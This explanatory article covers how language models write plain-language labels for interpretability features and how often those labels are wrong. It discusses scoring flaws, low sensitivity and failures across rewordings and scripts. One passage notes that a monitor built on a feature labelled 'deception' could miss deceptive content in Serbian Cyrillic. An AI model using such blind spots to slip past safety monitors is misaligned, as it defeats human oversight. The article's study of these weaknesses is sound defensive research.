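# Errors in automated feature labels and the interpretability claims built on them

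## What is a feature label, and how is it written?

A feature label is a short, plain-language description of what one component inside a language model responds to. Examples include "Cities", "say 8" and "references to neurons in brain-related contexts". Another language model writes most labels because there are millions of components. Researchers use labels to choose which components to study, annotate diagrams of a model's internal computation, change how a model behaves, and brief AI agents that look for hidden problems in other models. Conclusions that depend on a wrong label may also be wrong.

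### Features, and why there are so many

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activations. Early interpretability researchers studied single positions in that list, called neurons, and hoped that each would stand for one thing. But most neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of text, a property called polysemanticity. The usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model needs more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them. Google's PAIR research group gives the example of a model answering a question about *A Midsummer Night's Dream*. The model might use the concepts of Shakespeare, literature and nature even if none of them has its own neuron.

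A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It takes the activations x at one token and rewrites them as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + fₙ(x)·dₙ

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, fᵢ(x) measures how strongly that direction is present, and b is a constant. Training pushes the sum towards x while keeping almost every fᵢ(x) at zero. A feature is one of these directions together with its strength, and it "activates" on a token when its strength is above zero. Many researchers call a feature a latent and its label an explanation or interpretation. A transcoder is a relative of the SAE that uses sparse features to imitate the computation of a model layer, and researchers label those features in the same way.

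The person training the SAE chooses n, and larger SAEs have more specialised features. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) used SAEs of about 16,000 and 131,000 features on the same layers of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. In all their SAEs, fewer than 60 features were active on a given token. Each layer needs its own SAE, so covering all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B at the larger size would produce about 5.5 million features. At five minutes per feature, one person would need more than 200 working years to label them. EleutherAI, the non-profit research group behind the same project, compared human and machine labels in July 2024, using 350 features labelled by language models and 35 labelled by a person.

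### Where the method came from

OpenAI researchers first used a language model to write labels at scale in May 2023, before SAEs were in wide use, and they labeled neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) ran 60,000 text excerpts through GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, and picked the five that activated a given neuron most strongly. GPT-4 read those excerpts and wrote a description of the pattern. Then, in a separate step, GPT-4 received only the description and predicted how strongly the neuron would activate on each token of a text. The label's score, which later authors call the simulation score, came from the correlation between predicted and real activations.

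OpenAI labelled all 307,200 neurons and published the results. It said that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly and that GPT-4 did worse than human labellers. Just over 1,000 neurons (about 0.3%) had labels scoring 0.8 or higher. OpenAI presented the work as a step towards automating alignment research and expected labels to improve as the models writing them improved.

The limitations listed in the paper still apply. A short phrase may be unable to describe a neuron with complicated behaviour. The explanation is also based only on the text a neuron responds to, not on the neuron's later effects. A neuron that activates on full stops, for example, might be preparing a capital letter for the next word or counting sentences. The paper credits Leo Gao, a member of the team, with being the first to notice that the explanations were too broad.

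### The pipeline, step by step

SAEs gave researchers better units to label, but the labeling method stayed largely the same. Paulo and colleagues released their version of it as open software called Delphi. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne describe Delphi as the current standard.

The software first runs the model and its SAE over a large sample of text and records where every feature activates. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of general web text. In the 131,000-feature SAEs, an average of 15% of a layer's features never activated on that sample, which left the explainer with no examples to describe, and 30% activated no more than 200 times.

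The explainer, the language model that writes the label, receives 40 example snippets of 32 tokens each. One feature that Paulo and colleagues use as an illustration activates in fragments that a human reader would see as being about going back, such as "will return to about its", "and a return of responsibility", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat".

The explainer's prompt marks the activating tokens with brackets and lists how strongly the feature activated on each. The instructions are to be concise, skip uninformative examples, avoid listing several possible interpretations, and finish with a single description. For the illustrated feature, Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote that it activates on "prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change", often a return, reversal or shift. The label is defensible, but its opening is broader than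 the snippets support, and a reader who skims it could think the feature responds to movement in general. The prompt also gives the explainer no way to report that it found two patterns or none, so the output is a single confident phrase whatever the examples look like.

Finally, a scorer, either the same language model or a different one, tests the label on texts the explainer did not receive. Two scores have become standard.

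For the **detection score**, a scorer receives the label and a handful of texts and decides whether the feature activates anywhere in each text.

The **fuzzing score** measures how well a label identifies the tokens that activate a feature. The scorer reads texts in which some tokens are in brackets and decides whether the bracketed tokens fit the label. In some texts the brackets surround the activating tokens, and in the rest they surround other tokens.

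Fuzzing and detection scores are both the share of correct answers, so guessing gives about 0.5. Paulo and colleagues tested each label on 100 texts that activate the feature, drawn evenly from weak to strong activations, and 100 that don't. Their median label scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while a label chosen at random scored 0.51 on both. Labels written by a person for 100 features scored almost the same as theirs, at 0.75 and 0.74.

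The scores are meant to catch labels that are too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI's example is a feature that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad because it includes many uses of the word that don't activate the feature, and "stop after don't" is too narrow because it leaves out "stop" after "won't".

The choice of example texts changes the label. Paulo and colleagues labelled the same features twice, once from the texts with the strongest activations and once from texts sampled across the whole activation range. The two cases they present support opposite conclusions.

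| Feature | Examples given to the explainer | Label, shortened | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer | Strongest only | A buffer that separates, shields or protects | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Buffer | Whole range | Buffers, zones, cushions; also "buff" and "Buffy" | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Food | Strongest only | Food, eating, leftovers | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Food | Whole range | Tokens near prepositions, articles and words of possession or quantity | 0.57 | 0.54 |

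In one case, the explainer missed the television vampire slayer when it was given the strongest texts. In the other, noise in the weaker texts obscured a clear pattern. No single sampling rule gave the better label for both features. The 32-token window is another limit, and Paulo and colleagues expect the pipeline to give poor descriptions of features that depend on longer passages.

Price explains much of how people use the method. Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing a million labels with their setup costs about $200. Checking those labels with the detection test, using Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, would cost nearly $6,000, or about thirty times as much.

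### Features that act on the output

OpenAI's remark about full stops applies even more clearly to some SAE features, which make little sense from their activating texts alone. EleutherAI found one in Pythia, a small open model, that activated on a jumble of function words and punctuation marks. The explainer at first noted no interesting pattern. But the feature made female pronouns ("her", "she", "herself" and "hers") more likely to come next, and the words before them varied.

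An **output-centric feature** is one that is better described by what it makes the model say next than by the text that activates it. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B. When active, it makes the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description.

One way to look for such features takes little compute. In its last step, a model multiplies its internal state by a matrix W, which gives every token in the vocabulary a number called a logit. A higher logit makes the token more likely to come next. Multiplying a feature's direction dᵢ by the same matrix, W·dᵢ, shows which tokens the feature directly promotes and suppresses. This method leaves out what later layers do with the feature, so the list of promoted tokens may be uninformative for a feature in an early or middle layer.

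**Steering** is the more direct test. A researcher raises or lowers a feature's activation while the model runs and watches how the output changes. The simplest form adds a multiple α of the feature's direction dᵢ to the model's internal state x at each new token, giving x + α·dᵢ. Setting the feature's strength to zero shows what the model does without it. A label can be right about when a feature is active, which detection and fuzzing test, but wrong about what the feature causes, which steering tests, or the reverse.

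### What a visitor to a feature library sees

Most people see labels in a feature library, a searchable public collection of features with their labels and example texts. The largest is Neuronpedia, whose home page offers search over 50 million features and other vectors. Visitors can type words to find the features whose labels are closest in meaning, or submit a text to find the features that respond most strongly to it. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* also lists 8.6 million ordinary neurons with explanations from community researchers.

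According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, each feature has its own page, with the label at the top left. Below it are the promoted and suppressed tokens, the texts that activate the feature most strongly, and a box for testing the feature on one's own sentences. Visitors can vote on a label or add another. Only some labels have a score. One feature, labelled "documentation links and related topics", promotes "Introduction", "Concepts" and "Installation", and activates on 0.006% of tokens, or about one in 17,000. The label fits these tokens, but someone who saw only the tokens might have chosen "headings in software manuals".

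*Announcing Neuronpedia*, the library's launch post, warned that a feature's strongest examples can give a false impression and called live testing crucial to checking a researcher's understanding of the feature. The site provides a box for running these tests, but a visitor in a hurry may read only the label.

In June 2025 Neuronpedia changed how it writes many labels. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) introduced a prompt that gives the explainer a feature's promoted tokens and, separately, the tokens that directly follow each activation peak. If those following tokens share a pattern, the explainer answers in the form "say …". Lin's examples from Gemma-2-2B, another open Google model, show a clear improvement. The old method described one feature as a mix of locations, political words and code, but its promoted tokens were all cities, and the new label is "cities". For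 another feature, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had offered "citation numbers" under the old method. Every token that followed the feature's activation peaks was the number 8, so the new label is "say 8". The top promoted tokens didn't help there because they were unrelated to the number.

Lin conceded that the method might miss subtle patterns in longer texts, but said he had not yet found a case. Neuronpedia's settings page for the method, *np_max-act-logits*, lists the explainer's only inputs as 24 tokens around each peak and the ten most promoted tokens. The same page shows two labels for one feature in the first layer of Gemma-2-2B, "con" from Gemini 2.0 Flash and "science/tech" from GPT-4.1 nano. The text shown beside both is a phrase about a study population "non-consecutively included". Gemini seems to have described the word fragment, and GPT-4.1 nano the subject of the sentence. Another recent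 label on Neuronpedia consists of the explainer's working notes, including "Let's look for commonalities", and presumably nobody read it before it was published.

Another labelling method, from 2026, uses a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one turns activations into prose and the other turns the prose back into activations. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, fed SAE features into the first model and got passable labels for some of them. They called the attempt "super unscientific" and said they did not know why it sometimes worked. They also described the prompt wording, choice of data and model settings in ordinary labelling as "vibes-based".

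### The route from a label to a claim

A wrong label can mislead people searching the feature library, because the search compares their query with label text. The older method labelled one feature "citation numbers". If the newer label had not replaced this one, a researcher who searched for "citation" to learn how Gemma-2-2B handles references would find the wrong feature. Someone looking for features that produce digits would probably not find it.

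Users can also see labels without searching for them. According to Lin's post, the new labels for ten layers of Gemma-2-2B appear by default when a user hovers over a feature in an attribution graph, which maps the features active on one prompt and their estimated influence on one another. An annotator who groups features by meaning starts from those labels.

The researcher then steers the feature upwards, and more numerals appear in the output. That result fits the label "citation numbers", but "say 8" predicts it more exactly. A researcher who only wants to confirm that the feature has something to do with numbers, and doesn't check which numeral appears, will miss the mistake and may publish the finding that the model has a component for tracking citations.

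That paper's observation that raising this feature changes the output in a certain way holds under any label. Its statement that the model tracks citations is a **downstream claim**, meaning a conclusion about a model whose argument depends on a label being right.

Other people then reuse the claim, the label or both. Lin and Chanin ask readers to download Neuronpedia's labels, activations and other metadata in bulk instead of making repeated requests to the site. Someone who loads only the labels into a new tool won't have the example texts that could have exposed the error. Later users may be programs, including auditing agents, which are language models with tools and instructions to find out what another model is doing or hiding.

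### A wrong label or a badly formed feature

Sometimes the label is an adequate summary and the problem is with the feature itself. A bad label and a bad feature can lead to the same false claim, but they need different fixes.

Delphi labeled one feature in an SAE on Gemma-2-2B as detecting "short substrings", but Parkhamchuk and Payne found that it activates on tokens ending in "u". The feature's pattern is simple and consistent, so a new label corrects the error.

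Feature 62551 of an SAE on Gemma 3 27B is harder to label well. *How a failed experiment broke and fixed my view on feature*, a post about a new labelling method, lists the texts that activate it. The three strongest are about making money on Redbubble, a print-on-demand marketplace. The fourth looks like the questions page of a shop that sells honey. The seventh is a software release note about a bug fix, and the eighth is an article on Veerappan, an Indian forest bandit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote two labels for the feature. It based one, about Redbubble, on the five strongest texts. It based the other, about e-commerce guides, on a natural language autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations on those texts. Both labels describe the top of the list but not the rest, and perhaps no short phrase could cover it all.

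SAEs can produce poor features in several known ways. In splitting, several narrow features divide one concept between them. In absorption, a general feature fails to activate on certain cases because a more specific feature activates on them instead, so a feature for words beginning with "s" might not activate on "snake". Polysemanticity, the original problem with neurons, can also persist in SAE features. Parkhamchuk and Payne suspect that faults of this kind now limit automated labelling more than the explainers do, because experienced researchers with a full set of tools did not write labels that scored higher than Delphi's. They rightly call this evidence weak, because they also found that the scorer gave careful labels lower scores for their qualifications.

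Some features are easier to explain by the tokens they promote than by the texts that activate them, so activating texts alone may not show whether a feature is badly formed. EleutherAI's pronoun feature looked like a jumble until someone examined the tokens it promotes. The case against feature 62551 also rests on activating texts, so examining its promoted tokens might show that it is coherent. If not, a new label will not help. "E-commerce" may sound better than "Redbubble", but the feature would still mix shops, bug fixes and a bandit, and so would any experiment on it.

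## How often are automated labels wrong, and in what ways?

Studies of automated labels report different error rates because they count different things. In one sample of 50 labels that researchers checked by hand, 4% were false and 38% failed in some way. Tests on new text reveal further errors that a reader cannot find by comparing a label with the feature's example texts. For example, the feature may not activate on reworded or translated text, or on one branch of the topic that its label names.

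### The first test of machine-written labels

A label makes two predictions: the feature will activate on text that fits the label, and it will not activate on other text. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested both predictions on the neuron labels that GPT-4 had written for OpenAI's GPT-2 XL project. They took only the best of them, a random 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels with a simulation score of at least 0.8. (OpenAI's announcement had put that group at just over 1,000.)

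For the first prediction, they asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put each one into a sentence. On average, the neuron activated on 64% of these sentences. For the second, they searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covered them. GPT-3.5 judged that it covered half of the strings. The neuron labelled "days of the week" activated in a sentence about a music class on Wednesday but not in one about Thursday, and it also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia.

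They also replaced a neuron's activation on one prompt with its activation on another, to see whether the model's answer changed as the label implied. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random.

Many of the labels were also too vague to test properly. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food, the ingredients of a pizza, or both. A label like that is hard to prove wrong and could fit many different features.

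These figures do not carry over directly to SAE features. Most neurons are polysemantic, so a short label was likely to fit them badly. GPT-3.5's word lists also weight rare and common words equally, so the neurons may have matched their labels more often in ordinary text.

### Fifty labels checked by hand

For SAE features, the most detailed count by kind of error comes from Parkhamchuk and Payne. They took the first 50 features of an SAE on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, generated a label for each with Delphi, and wrote a human label for comparison. A good label had to meet five criteria:

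- it accounts for most of the feature's activations;
- it fits in one or two brief sentences;
- it holds up against edge cases and weaker activations;
- it has a clear scope;
- it states any clear effect on the model's output.

Nineteen of the 50 labels failed at least one criterion. Parkhamchuk and Payne sorted them into four groups.

The audit classified seven labels as lacking sensitivity because their scope was wrong. For feature 20, Delphi listed tokens exhaustively but missed a pattern involving paragraph breaks. Another feature responds to recorded evidence, so the label "video" would be too broad, as sentences about music videos showed.

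Another seven features appeared to be output-centric, but this was missing from their automated labels. The human label for feature 11 was "this feature anticipates the next token being related to applications", while Delphi described patterns in the preceding text. Delphi doesn't use the tokens a feature promotes, so it had no evidence for the better label.

Two labels were factually wrong. One was "short substrings", for a feature that activates on tokens ending in "u". The other attributed a feature's activation to the preposition "on", when the feature responds to nouns related to television. The second mistake is understandable, since "on" often comes just before "television".

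The last three were accurate but hard to use. Delphi's label for feature 44 was 89 words long and listed days of the week and time ranges. Parkhamchuk and Payne described the same pattern, temporal information in formal event announcements, in 14 words.

"38% fail" and "4% are false" are both correct for the same 50 labels, because the 38% includes every label that broke any criterion, even brevity, and the 4% includes only the two that named the wrong pattern. There are reasonable figures in between. Parkhamchuk and Payne call automated labels for output-centric features wrong, and adding the seven labels of that kind to the two false ones gives 18%. Also adding the seven with the wrong scope gives 32%, which leaves out only the labels that were hard to read.

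The share of false labels is 4%, so citing 38% overstates it more than ninefold. But the 4% figure understates the share of misleading labels, because a label can mislead without being false. For example, a researcher who relied on Delphi's label for feature 11 would describe the feature as responding to the previous words, when it helps the model produce the next word.

These estimates are imprecise because they come from only 50 labels. The standard 95% intervals are about 26% to 52% for the failure rate and about 1% to 14% for false labels. One small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote all the labels. The features all came from one layer near the end of the network, and output-centric features may be less common in earlier layers.

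### What the strongest examples leave out

Several of these failures happen because explainers often work from a feature's strongest examples, which are a small and unusual part of its activity. For example, a feature that activates on one token in 10,000 would activate about 3,000 times in the 30 million tokens that Parkhamchuk and Payne used, and its 40 strongest examples would be 1.3% of those activations.

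Parkhamchuk and Payne found that a feature's strongest activations often look clean and suggest one coherent pattern. The weaker activations, which they put at more than 98% of the total, look different and much noisier. A label written from only the strongest activations may therefore fit all of them and still describe only a small part of what the feature does.

A label describes a feature's strong activations, but a researcher who finds the feature active on their own prompt will usually be looking at a weaker one, because nearly all activations are weaker. The researcher is then applying the label to a case it was not written for. Weak activations do change the model's internal state less than strong ones, because each feature contributes to the SAE's sum in proportion to its strength. If weak activations are mostly noise, a label is right to ignore them.

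Sampling from the whole range does not reliably solve the problem, as the "buffer" and "food" features in Paulo and colleagues' comparison showed. Evidence about a feature's outputs may also help. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) found that combining input-based and output-based descriptions gave the best results on both input-based and output-based tests.

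### Features that don't activate when they should

A feature's example texts show when it activates, but not which similar texts fail to activate it. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on texts similar to its activating examples. In the audit, "sensitivity" instead refers to the scope of a label.

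Their test has four steps:

1. Collect 15 short snippets that activate the feature, 10 of them the strongest and 5 sampled with a preference for stronger activations.
2. Give the snippets to GPT-4.1-mini and ask for 10 new texts like them.
3. Run the new texts through the model and its SAE.
4. Count the share that activate the feature.

If the snippets all mention watermelons, for example, GPT-4.1-mini writes new sentences that mention watermelons.

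The prompt contains no label, so a bad label cannot cause a low score. When Tian and colleagues added automated labels to the prompt in early experiments, the new texts activated the features less often. Based on the samples they inspected, they believe this happened because some labels were too general and imprecise.

They applied the test to an SAE with about a million features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well. But among 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard interpretability test, 82 (6%) activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 (2%) on a fifth or fewer. A reader would probably consider these features well understood.

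Some generated texts may have failed to activate their feature because GPT-4.1-mini wrote poor imitations. To check, the researchers mixed 62 such texts with real activating texts and texts written for other features, and didn't tell human annotators which was which. The annotators rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of the real activating texts.

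The 6% figure applies only to common features with fairly simple triggers. Tian and colleagues excluded any feature that activated too rarely to supply 15 snippets from 2 million tokens, and any that often failed to activate when its snippets were shortened. These rules removed 79% of the features sampled from this SAE. The rate could be quite different for rare features and for those that depend on longer passages.

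Parkhamchuk and Payne cite this work as finding that the majority of interpretable features have poor sensitivity. That overstates the result, since the cited paper uses the word "many" and 6% is far from a majority.

Sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew. Across a set of SAEs on the same layer, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for those with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about a million. Seven SAE designs showed the same trend. Larger SAEs have more specific features, but on average each feature activates less reliably on the kind of text it represents.

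One known cause of wrong labels is absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one activates instead. Suppose an SAE has one feature for mathematics and another for algebra. If the algebra feature's direction already includes the mathematics direction, the SAE can represent an algebra text with the algebra feature alone. Training pushes the SAE to use few features at a time, so the mathematics feature stops activating on algebra.

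The explainer sees only texts on which the mathematics feature is active. If those texts are about geometry, calculus and statistics, the explainer would reasonably label the feature "mathematics". That label fits every example, but the examples don't show that the feature is inactive on algebra. A researcher who later gives the model an algebra problem and finds the feature inactive could wrongly conclude that the model does not treat the problem as mathematics.

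### Rewordings, languages and scripts

The same kind of gap appears when a text's form changes but its meaning doesn't. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with Serbian, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A fixed rule converts one script into the other without losing information, so a sentence can change script without changing its language, wording or meaning.

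Karne studied Gemma-3-27B using feature labels from Neuronpedia, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had written. The test set started with 300 professionally translated sentences from news, educational and travel texts in English, Russian and Serbian. Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrased each sentence, and native speakers checked the paraphrases.

Karne tested only features that activated on both the English sentence and the Russian paraphrase. The two texts differ in language, script and wording, so a feature that activates on both probably tracks something about the meaning. The feature's label also had to describe content, such as "airport", rather than a surface property, such as "Cyrillic characters". Karne then counted how often the feature failed to activate on other versions of the same sentence. The table gives these miss rates for the Claude labels.

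| Layer | English, reworded | Russian, original wording | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

Rewording an English sentence lost 7% to 15% of the activations. Serbian lost more, and at layer 53 the average loss across its two scripts was about four times the English rate. The sentences are identical in both scripts, but by layer 53 the Cyrillic version lost 1.35 times as many activations as the Latin one. Gemini's labels gave almost the same ratio. A feature labelled "airport" activated on the English, Russian and Serbian Latin versions of a sentence about the airport in Timbuktu, but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version.

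Karne suggests that features work best on the forms of text that a model saw most during training. English dominates web text, Russian is much less common, and Serbian is rarer still, probably more so in Cyrillic than in Latin script. The order of the miss rates fits this explanation, but the experiment does not test it.

Two aspects of the test design probably make the gap look larger than it is. Karne selected the features for their response to English and Russian, which partly explains the low miss rates in those languages, and Karne treats the size of the Serbian gap as an upper bound. This selection does not bias the comparison between the two Serbian scripts. The test also checks only the last token of each sentence, so it counts a feature that activated only earlier in the sentence as a miss. A related feature may also have activated in place of the missing one, in which case the model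 still represented the content.

The same paper includes a smaller, more direct check of the labels, in which Karne examined 60 misses by hand. The label fit the feature's strongest examples, at least partly, in 92% of cases, but the labelled concept was present, at least partly, in only 58% of the sentences the feature had missed. In the other 42%, the feature had activated on the English and Russian versions of a sentence that did not contain the concept. The label had captured only part of what activates the feature, so these misses were due more to the label than to the translation. Karne was the only judge and could see which script the feature had missed, so the split is approximate.

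In layer 16, the selected features also activated on more than a fifth of unrelated sentences, so some of them cannot be specific to their labeled topics.

For safety work, the practical risk is treating a feature's inactivity as evidence that the labelled concept is absent. Karne gives the hypothetical case of an auditor who monitors a model using a feature labelled "deception". If the feature detects deception mainly in English, the same content in Serbian could pass unnoticed, and the auditor could not tell this from the label.

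### Comparing the kinds of error

Later checks also found errors, but none of them gives a base rate. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe the features of Llama-3.1-8B, using Neuronpedia's labels as the correct answers. A judging model compared each new description with the Neuronpedia label. The researchers then examined 100 cases in which the judge had found no similarity, and traced 43.5% of them to Neuronpedia labels that were ambiguous, noisy or wrong. For example, Neuronpedia labeled a feature that activates on phrases such as "rather than" as "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes". The trained model correctly described it as being about comparisons and contrasts. Because the researchers examined only cases of complete disagreement, bad labels were bound to be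 more common in their sample than in the library as a whole.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) tested whether people could use a label to tell which of two similar texts activated a feature. Three annotators each did this for 50 labels. With labels from the best method, they chose correctly 43.67 times out of 50 on average, compared with 25 for guessing. They were therefore wrong about 13% of the time, though some of those mistakes were probably the annotators' own.

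Researchers also classify errors differently. *FADE* (2025) scores a label on clarity, responsiveness, purity and faithfulness, which together cover the label's wording, the feature's response to the concept and the feature's effect on the model's output. *DECODE* (2026) assigns diagnostic categories to 16,384 features with help from experts, and it has separate categories for missed syntax and missed context.

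The table below sorts the errors by the kind of claim each would undermine. The rates cover different units (labels, features, test strings, and pairs of a feature and a sentence), so they can't be added or averaged.

| Kind of error | Example | Measured rate | Sample | Claim it would spoil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False label | "On" for a feature that responds to television nouns | 4% of labels | 50 features of Gemma-2-2B, Parkhamchuk and Payne | The model has a component for this concept |
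| Wrong scope | A paragraph-break pattern missing from the label | 14% of labels | Same 50 features | This is the full range of text the component handles |
| Output effect missed | Feature 11, which anticipates words about applications | 14% of labels | Same 50 features | The component detects something in the text so far |
| Hard to read | 89 words for a 14-word pattern | 6% of labels | Same 50 features | Few claims directly, but a reader may skim the label and misread it |
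| Vague wording | "Pizza and related food items" | Over 30% of labels contain "related to" | OpenAI's GPT-2 XL labels, Huang and colleagues | Any claim that needs a clear boundary around the concept |
| No activation on text that fits the label | "Days of the week" neuron inactive on Thursday | 36% of fitting test strings | 300 high-scoring GPT-2 XL neurons, Huang and colleagues | The component responds to the whole category |
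| Activation on text outside the label | The same neuron active in a sentence about Philadelphia | 50% of activating strings | Same 300 neurons | The component was active, so the concept was present |
| Low sensitivity, including absorption | A "mathematics" feature inactive on algebra | 6% of interpretable features activate on half or fewer of similar new texts | 1,347 features of Gemma 2 2B, Tian and colleagues | The component was inactive, so the concept was absent |
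| Failure on a rewording | An English sentence and its paraphrase | 7–15% of feature–sentence pairs | 6,843 pairs in Gemma-3-27B, Karne | The component tracks meaning, whatever the wording |
| Failure in another language or script | "Airport" feature inactive on Serbian Cyrillic | 20–35% of feature–sentence pairs | Same 6,843 pairs | A monitor built on this feature works in every language |

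## Why do label scores miss these errors?

A label can score well on detection and fuzzing and still be far too broad, fit dozens of other features, or describe something the model never learned. More accurate labels sometimes score lower, because the language model doing the scoring applies them badly.

### How a vague label scores 98.5%

Suppose a feature activates only on tennis scores, such as "6–4, 6–3", and the explainer labels it "sports". A scorer then reads the usual 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts. The scoring prompt in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) allows only a 1 or a 0 for each text, so the scorer cannot answer "partly".

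All 100 tennis texts are about sport, so the scorer accepts them all. The other 100 are random samples of general web text. If 3% of web text is about sport, the scorer wrongly accepts about three of these and rejects 97. Its accuracy is (100 + 97) / 200, or 98.5%. The correct label, "tennis scores", could score at most 1.5 percentage points higher.

In general, if the scorer accepts a share R of the activating texts and wrongly accepts a share F of the others, then:

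score = (R + 1 − F) / 2

When the non-activating texts are random, F is roughly how common the label's topic is, which is small for almost any topic. Making a label too broad therefore lowers its score only slightly, much less than making it too narrow, which reduces R. If half of the activating texts come from Grand Slam finals, the label "scores in Grand Slam finals" gets (0.5 + 1) / 2, or 75%. Anyone who picks the label with the highest score would choose "sports" instead.

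Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from the whole activation range scored higher on average than labels written from the strongest examples, but also tended to be too broad. That breadth may explain some of their higher scores.

The result depends on which non-activating texts the scorer reads. If all 100 were football and cricket reports, the scorer would accept every one, F would be 1, and "sports" would score 50%, the same as guessing. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that this choice needs refinement, and other researchers have since proposed harder texts.

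Scoring a label on equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts also doesn't account for how rare features are. According to Paulo and colleagues, each SAE feature activates in less than 0.01% of contexts. In a million texts, the tennis feature would activate in fewer than 100, while 30,000 would be about sport. A researcher who relied on the label "sports" and expected the feature to activate on every text about sport would be wrong about more than 99% of those texts.

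Fuzzing can catch a label that names the right topic but the wrong words, though a label that names the right words and ignores their context can still score well. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using fuzzing and detection together, but the label "sports" could score well on both if the marked tokens in the non-activating examples are ordinary words.

### Test items that give away the answer

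The way test items are built can make a score hard to interpret. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia stores for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. The software had cut each activating example to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the peak fell on the ninth token in 91.3% of these examples. Chen wrote a rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked. The rule was right 97.9% of the time, counting activating and non-activating examples equally, while the language models that had read the labels were right 83.8% of the time.

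The stored runs do not record which tokens were marked, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the software's code, after inferring which version was used. When Chen instead assumed random positions for the marks on non-activating examples, the rule scored 88.0%, and its lead over the language models was no longer statistically significant. A second rule, which only counts the marks and so does not depend on their positions, scored 96.9%.

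The language models showed little sign of using the ninth-token shortcut. They scored well below the rule, and they rarely followed it in the few examples where it gave the wrong answer. Random labels scored close to chance in Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, which would be hard to explain if the scorer could answer without the label. Chen could not rule out that the scorers made some use of the number of marks.

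The shortcut makes a score of 0.84 weak evidence on its own, since a rule that doesn't use the label can score higher on the same items. Comparisons between features may be more reliable. With one scorer and 49 features, Chen found lower simulation scores on ordinary stretches of text than on Neuronpedia's snippets (0.331 against 0.478), but the features ranked in a similar order. Chen cautions that this test might have missed a partial reordering.

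Chen also found a leak in the current version of Delphi. In Chen's run, the explainer had already received 10 of the 50 activating test examples for each feature.

### Careful labels, lower scores

After their 50-feature audit, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared three ways of writing labels on 27 features. Delphi generated one set. An agent wrote another, using tools to look up activations, test its own example sentences, steer the model and revise its label. Interpretability researchers wrote the third with Neuronpedia, where they could test prompts and steer the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the scorer for detection and fuzzing. The embedding score instead converts the label and the texts into vectors and checks whether the label lies closer to the texts that activate the feature than to those that don't.

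| Label writer | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features with the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The post's summary gives 58% for the humans, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi. The humans' 58% is their detection score alone, and their comparable figure is 67.6%.

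Parkhamchuk and Payne offer two explanations. One is that the scorer gives careful labels lower scores. The researchers wrote theirs to meet the audit's five criteria, and the qualifications this requires may make a label harder to apply. The other is that many features have no clean description, so no label can score well on them.

Feature 1 is strong evidence for the scorer explanation. Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The human label, which described the feature as activating on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far" and on "to" in "to date", scored 59%. But any text that fits Delphi's label also fits the human one. A scorer that applied the human label literally would have accepted all the same texts, plus the occasional random text containing "thus far" or "to date". Those extra texts could not have lowered the score by 38 points, so most of the drop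 probably came from the scorer.

Feature 7 supports the same conclusion. Its human label, which described grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, held up when the researchers tested it by hand but scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing. Scores this far below 50% mean the scorer tended to give the wrong answer.

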